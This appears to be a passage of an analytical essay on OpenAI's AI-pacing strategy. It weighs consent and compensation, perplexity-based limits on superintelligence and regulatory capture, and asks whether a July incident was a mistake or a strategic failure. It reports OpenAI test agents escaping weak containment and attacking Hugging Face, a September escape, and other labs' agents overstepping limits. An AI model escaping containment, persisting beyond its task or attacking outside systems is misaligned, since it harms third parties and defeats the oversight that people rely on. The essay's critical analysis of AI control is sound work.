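The second step is the weak one. Altman illustrated it with the idea of a single San Francisco laboratory holding the technology and handing out its benefits, which he called "a completely unacceptable trade-off". Stanciuc (2026), in *Sam Altman tells Politico the world "should accept some harm from AI"*, reports that Anthropic replied that its proposed rules would apply only to the most advanced models. A government can restrict those and leave people free to use the rest, so there are options besides a single gatekeeper and the present pace.

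A deeper objection is that the argument adds up gains and losses without regard to who gets which. Suppose a new technology earns 1,000 people $10,000 each and costs one firm $1 million. Together they are $9 million better off, but the firm has lost $1 million and never agreed to the risk. Hugging Face was in that firm's position in July, when it was harmed by a test it didn't know about and had no reason to want. Researchers who try a new drug on people normally need their informed consent first, but OpenAI's agents in effect enrolled Hugging Face in a trial without its consent.

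California similarly argues that the public shouldn't bear the cost of protecting itself from AI companies' experiments. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, accused AI companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, of "gambling with our lives" (Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*). His complaint is that the companies are risking something that belongs to other people.

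If every person could veto a risk to themselves, nobody could drive a car. Drivers put pedestrians at risk without asking them, and most people accept this because elected governments set the rules, drivers need licences, and a careless driver's insurance pays for the damage. The objection about consent is therefore more convincing as a demand for public rules and compensation than as a reason to forbid all risk.

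OpenAI can point out that its leaders called for public rules as early as 2023. Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted people to decide the limits and goals of very powerful systems democratically (The Decoder's *OpenAI bosses share some thoughts on how to control a superintelligence*). The November essay also leaves it to society to decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But OpenAI ran the July tests without waiting for a democratic decision or giving anyone outside the company a say.

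Compensation is a harder problem. Amodei wants AI companies to pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, and Mowshowitz (2026) quotes this position with approval in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. That rule would cover a badly run test, but if a careful laboratory had an accident, the victim would still bear the loss. Making the laboratory pay in either case would better answer the objection about consent and give the laboratory a reason to count other people's losses when deciding whether to run a test.

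Altman's argument about access doesn't justify the July attack, because he was talking about what people do with AI they are free to use. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a prototype that no customer could use, so the harm to Hugging Face didn't give anyone more freedom or better tools. Altman also told Politico that the world should not accept a serious loss of control. California's lawyers use "loss of control" for the July attack. Altman probably means something much worse, but he hasn't explained what he would count as serious.

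### Limits on how far AI surpasses people

In their November essay Altman and Brockman went further than in earlier calls for pacing. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than people, and they wrote that OpenAI would "rather never build superintelligence" than give up human control of the future. The reasoning goes like this:

1. Even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond people's control if it were vastly beyond their understanding.
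2. People must stay in control of the future.
3. A laboratory that keeps to a limit alone will fall behind rivals that don't.
4. Therefore laboratories should agree on limits to how far AI surpasses people, and pass each one only after showing that they have adequate safeguards.

In the first premise, OpenAI's leaders accept that good training might not be enough. This is a large concession, because until then OpenAI had mostly treated control as a matter of training models well and monitoring them. It also gives the employees' warning more weight. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's own abilities grow.

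OpenAI proposes measuring progress towards a limit by perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ" (Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. As the model reads a passage, it gives a probability to every possible next token. If the *n* tokens that actually came next had probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, the perplexity is 1 divided by the *n*th root of their product. For three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the product is 1/64, its cube root is 1/4, and the perplexity is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model gets a lower score, so a limit would forbid scores below a certain number.

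Perplexity takes little compute to measure, and a laboratory can track it while a model is still in training. But laboratories would have to test on the same text, one that none of them had trained on, and adjust for differences in how their models split text into tokens. Fairly small models already beat people at guessing the next token, so someone would also have to work out which score corresponds to "much smarter than people". And perplexity measures little of what went wrong in July, when the danger came from persistence learned in later training, weak containment and hundreds of agents working together. Two models with the same score could behave very differently in such a test. Altman and Brockman partly allow for this by tying the first threshold to whether people can still monitor what models do.

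The education researcher Stephen Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, called the proposal "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". Limits that can rise aren't necessarily empty. A new driver may be limited to cars until they pass further tests for a lorry or a bus, but an examiner decides whether they have passed. Constantin points out that Altman and Brockman don't specify the first limit, who would check on the laboratories, or what would happen to one that broke the rules. Without those details, Downes is close to right. Agreement may also be hard to reach. The Information, in *OpenAI’s ‘Pacing 2.0’ Problem*, reported in October that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals under discussion in the industry, and predicted that OpenAI would soon find it difficult to get rivals to accept one.

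If the laboratories did agree, they might write rules that suited themselves. When the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI warned about their own products in September, ABC News asked what they stood to gain (*Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). They might gain protection from competitors. If proving that a model's safeguards are adequate cost $50 million, a laboratory that spends $10 billion a year would need only 0.5 per cent of its budget, but a start-up with $100 million would have to spend half its money. In July Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, presented wide access to AI as a safeguard against a future controlled by a handful of companies and governments (Axios, *AI's manifesto war*, 2026). Meta competes with OpenAI, so he has his own interest in the matter.

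OpenAI's main reply is that strict rules should apply only to the most capable systems. In 2023 Altman and his co-authors warned against applying similar standards to technology "far below this bar", and a start-up that adapts existing models would stay below it. In the November essay, he and Brockman also list competition as a protection against concentrated power. Their proposed ceiling wouldn't entrench anyone by itself, because it would hold back the leading laboratory first and let others catch up, but the cost of proving safeguards could.

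A threshold based on monitoring might also forbid publishing open models that reach it, because a developer can't monitor how people use a model after they download it. OpenAI signed a public letter supporting open models in July, according to Axios. A high threshold would not affect today's open models, but future ones will eventually reach it if open models keep improving. A rule prompted partly by the attack on Hugging Face could then restrict Hugging Face's business and the kind of model it used to investigate the attack.

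### Can OpenAI call the attack a mistake and keep the strategy?

Altman can consistently call the attack "a complete mistake" and defend the strategy if OpenAI carried out a sound plan badly, but not if the plan itself makes such attacks likely. Similarly, a restaurant might promise to deliver meals within 30 minutes, and one of its drivers might hit a cyclist. If the driver had plenty of time but was looking at his phone, the owner can call the crash a mistake and continue to promise 30-minute delivery. If drivers can arrive on time only by speeding, another crash will happen eventually, and the owner has to change the promise.

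The missing monitors and the response to the June alert suggest bad execution, since OpenAI could have fixed both without giving up its plan to build stronger models.

Mowshowitz doubts that good execution is enough. He describes Amodei as believing that "operational excellence" and a moderate amount of caution can make AI's risks acceptable. OpenAI's strategy rests on much the same belief. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems but thinks even the best current practice is badly inadequate for superintelligence. If he is right, OpenAI's strategy could be unsafe for later models even if the July attack was an avoidable mistake.

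Altman could also be consistent by arguing that the old version of the strategy was wrong and the new one is right, since OpenAI now asks for more evidence before going ahead than it did in July. But he would then be admitting that the problem went beyond a single bad test, and he isn't reported to have said that at DealBook.

The most direct evidence would be the staff's messages about the June alert and the July restart. If staff misread the alert or trusted the repair, the fault lay mainly in execution. If they knew about the danger and went ahead to keep a release on schedule, the fault lay in the strategy, or at least in the hurry that came with it.

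Over a longer period, outsiders could track how often agents escape or attack other systems as models improve, if OpenAI repeated the same tests on each new model, under the same safeguards, and published the results. If the rate falls as the models grow more capable, the safeguards are keeping up. But a falling rate may not be enough. Suppose better safeguards cut escapes from one in 10,000 runs to one in 100,000, while OpenAI goes from 1 million runs to 20 million. The number of escapes would still rise from 100 to 200, which would count against the strategy even though its execution had improved.

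The September escape is ambiguous in the same way. The bad configuration behind it was an ordinary execution error, but it happened when OpenAI's engineers had every reason to be careful. If such errors keep happening under those conditions, OpenAI needs a strategy that allows for them.

Other laboratories' agents have also overstepped their limits, which suggests that the trouble isn't unique to OpenAI's management. However, those laboratories follow broadly the same strategy, so nobody can observe how a leading company with a very different strategy would have fared.

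It would also help to know how often OpenAI chooses safety when it conflicts with the schedule. The company could publish how many times its reviewers have asked for a delay, how many times they got one, and whether the people who asked still work there.
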